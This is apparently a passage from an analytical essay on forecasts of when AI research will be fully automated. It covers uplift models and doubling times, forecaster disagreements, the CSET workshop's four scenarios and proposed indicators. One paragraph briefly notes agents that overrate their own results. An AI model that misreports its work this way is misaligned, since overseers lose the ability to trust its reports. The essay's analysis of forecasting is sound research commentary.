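| Uplift is 1.2 today, not 2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32, not 20 | 25 | September 2028 |
| U − 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| U − 1 doubles every 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |

The doubling time matters a great deal, but there is little evidence for it. Anthropic's staff surveys put uplift at 1.25 with a model from September 2025 and at 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later, which implies a doubling time of two months. Adjusting for Mythos Preview being unusually far above the trend raises this to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower. The surveys also aren't quite comparable, because the 1.25 is the median of a group selected for heavy use of Claude Code and the 4 is a geometric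 mean.

Kokotajlo argues that staff overconfidence would not distort the doubling time unless it had grown. This holds if staff exaggerate the gain above 1 (U − 1) by a constant proportion. But if they overstate their total speed (U) by a constant factor of about 1.5, as participants in METR's trial did, the true values of U would be 0.83 and 2.7. U − 1 would then start below zero, so it would have no doubling time.

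All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same three people chose the inputs for each method. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, but acknowledge that they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his own uplift values. Also, nobody knows how much a company will be earning when AI can do all its coding.

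The AI Futures Project's August update moved its forecasts slightly earlier and was still the latest on its site in late November, so it predates METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The forecasts also now assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows. If a government or company slows development and the predicted dates pass, people will disagree about whether the forecasts were wrong.

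### Disagreement within one team

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and mostly the same data, but in April their medians for the automated coder were two years apart. Lifland moves the model's dates later to allow for mistakes nobody has found yet, and with good reason. In April 2025 the old model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, while he personally said 2030, which he now thinks was closer. He also suspects that a shortage of good training data could slow progress more than the model allows.

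Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also found the model overconfident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent. One of his concerns is that agents' technical skill could improve faster than their judgement and trustworthiness. Greenblatt's experience with agents that overrate their own results suggests this is a real problem. But Halstead had also seen early results from a group called P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and these made him expect automation sooner.

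In the discussion of the August update, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not moved closer together, even though Kokotajlo now expected expert-level AI within two and a half years. The authors agreed that this was somewhat concerning. More evidence should normally bring the forecasts of two people using the same model closer together, unless they disagree mainly about what the model leaves out.

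### How other forecasters did

Other forecasters made errors in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a top score of 88 per cent by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81 per cent. The shortfall may be due to the benchmark's flawed tests as much as to the models.

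Anthropic's forecast of what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, the boldest from any company, looks unlikely to come true. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt put the chance at about 6 per cent, though he thought such systems were plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Full autonomy was still at zero on Anthropic's own automation index in August 2026, which supports his doubts about the date. But he was probably too cautious about this year's speedup, since he expected a much smaller one than METR's central estimate.

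Malcolm Murray, who contributed to the International AI Safety Report, is sceptical. He argues in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* that a scenario like AI 2027 would require AI with far more practical, real-world skills. Agents have gained some of these, such as finding faults in tens of thousands of training jobs, but tests of open-ended research show that they still lack others. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the American policy institute IFP, takes a position between the two camps. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but says that much less is known about how far this would accelerate AI capabilities.

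### Four pictures of automated research

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants included Greenblatt, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and Sayash Kapoor, one of the main sceptics. *When AI Builds AI*, an account of the workshop by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), reports that participants often talked past each other because they expected automation to proceed in different ways.

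| Picture | What happens as AI takes over more work | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each gain speeds up the next, and early bottlenecks soon give way | Less and less |
| Fizzle | Automation continues, but the extra research brings too little improvement to sustain itself | Less, while capabilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | Some activities stay hard to automate and set the overall pace | The hard activities |
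| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | New work, possibly amid very fast progress |

The evidence from 2026 fits several of these views. We would expect a doubled pace at Anthropic early in an intelligence explosion, but it could also be the last big gain before a fizzle, or result from people doing new kinds of work alongside agents. Amdahl's law also allows research to speed up considerably before the remaining human tasks take up most of the time.

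Toner and colleagues also found that both camps have assumptions that can explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress blamed a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed clumsy software around the model, which they thought engineers would soon fix. Similarly, as the share of automated tasks grows, one camp can read it as the start of a feedback loop, and the other as quick progress on the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, which will stall once those are done.

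People can still test such explanations if they commit to them early. Someone who blames clumsy software should expect a large improvement once the software gets better. Someone who thinks agents are only finishing the easy tasks should expect progress to slow as those tasks run out, and should be able to name tasks agents will not manage in the next year or two. The sceptics' account weakens each time agents take over work from that list, as does the proponents' whenever a "temporary" obstacle remains after another generation of models.

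Workshop participants also disagreed about what would follow if AI research were fully automated. Some thought it obvious that an AI so good at AI research would have broad abilities. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the real world, before it was much use in fields such as biomedicine or manufacturing. The answer depends partly on sample efficiency, which is how much an AI can learn from a few examples. An AI with high sample efficiency could move quickly from improving algorithms to running a factory, whereas one with low sample efficiency might transform AI companies while the rest of the economy had time to respond.

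### Which indicators could settle it?

Participants thought three indicators were both especially valuable and feasible to collect: the length of tasks that AI can finish, the measured pace of AI research, and researchers' own impressions. All three now exist in some form, but each has had problems. METR's tasks became too short, its estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and staff have repeatedly overestimated how much AI helps them.

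Toner and colleagues rated three other indicators as valuable but harder to collect: performance on messy tasks, the size and sophistication of the work that companies delegate, and the ability to pick up new facts and skills on the job. OpenAI's figures on unaided success offer some evidence on the first two. Learning on the job has no measure comparable to METR's time horizon, although an agent that forgot what it had learned after each task would struggle to run a research programme for months.

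The workshop report sorts tests of AI research into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, proposing ideas, and setting a direction for the whole programme. It came out in January 2026 and reported no known benchmarks for the top two levels. Since then, Jaffe and Sherburn's study and Baig and colleagues' benchmark have covered parts of the third level, and Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended projects come close to the fourth. How quickly agents move from one level to the next might help predict when AI research will be fully automated. But there is little data yet on the upper levels, and Toner and colleagues warn that much of it may arrive only shortly before agents master the last one.

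The most useful record for telling Amdahl's law from the expanding pie would be a list of the tasks researchers do, updated every few months. Under Amdahl's law, the same hard-to-automate tasks would remain with humans in each update. If the pie is expanding, new human tasks would keep appearing as agents took over the old ones. In an explosion, the human share of the list would shrink towards nothing. Companies could also disclose how long they use their best models internally before release. A growing gap would suggest that they value a model's help with research more than the revenue from selling it. It would also be a sign to outsiders that public models were becoming a poor guide to what was happening inside the companies.
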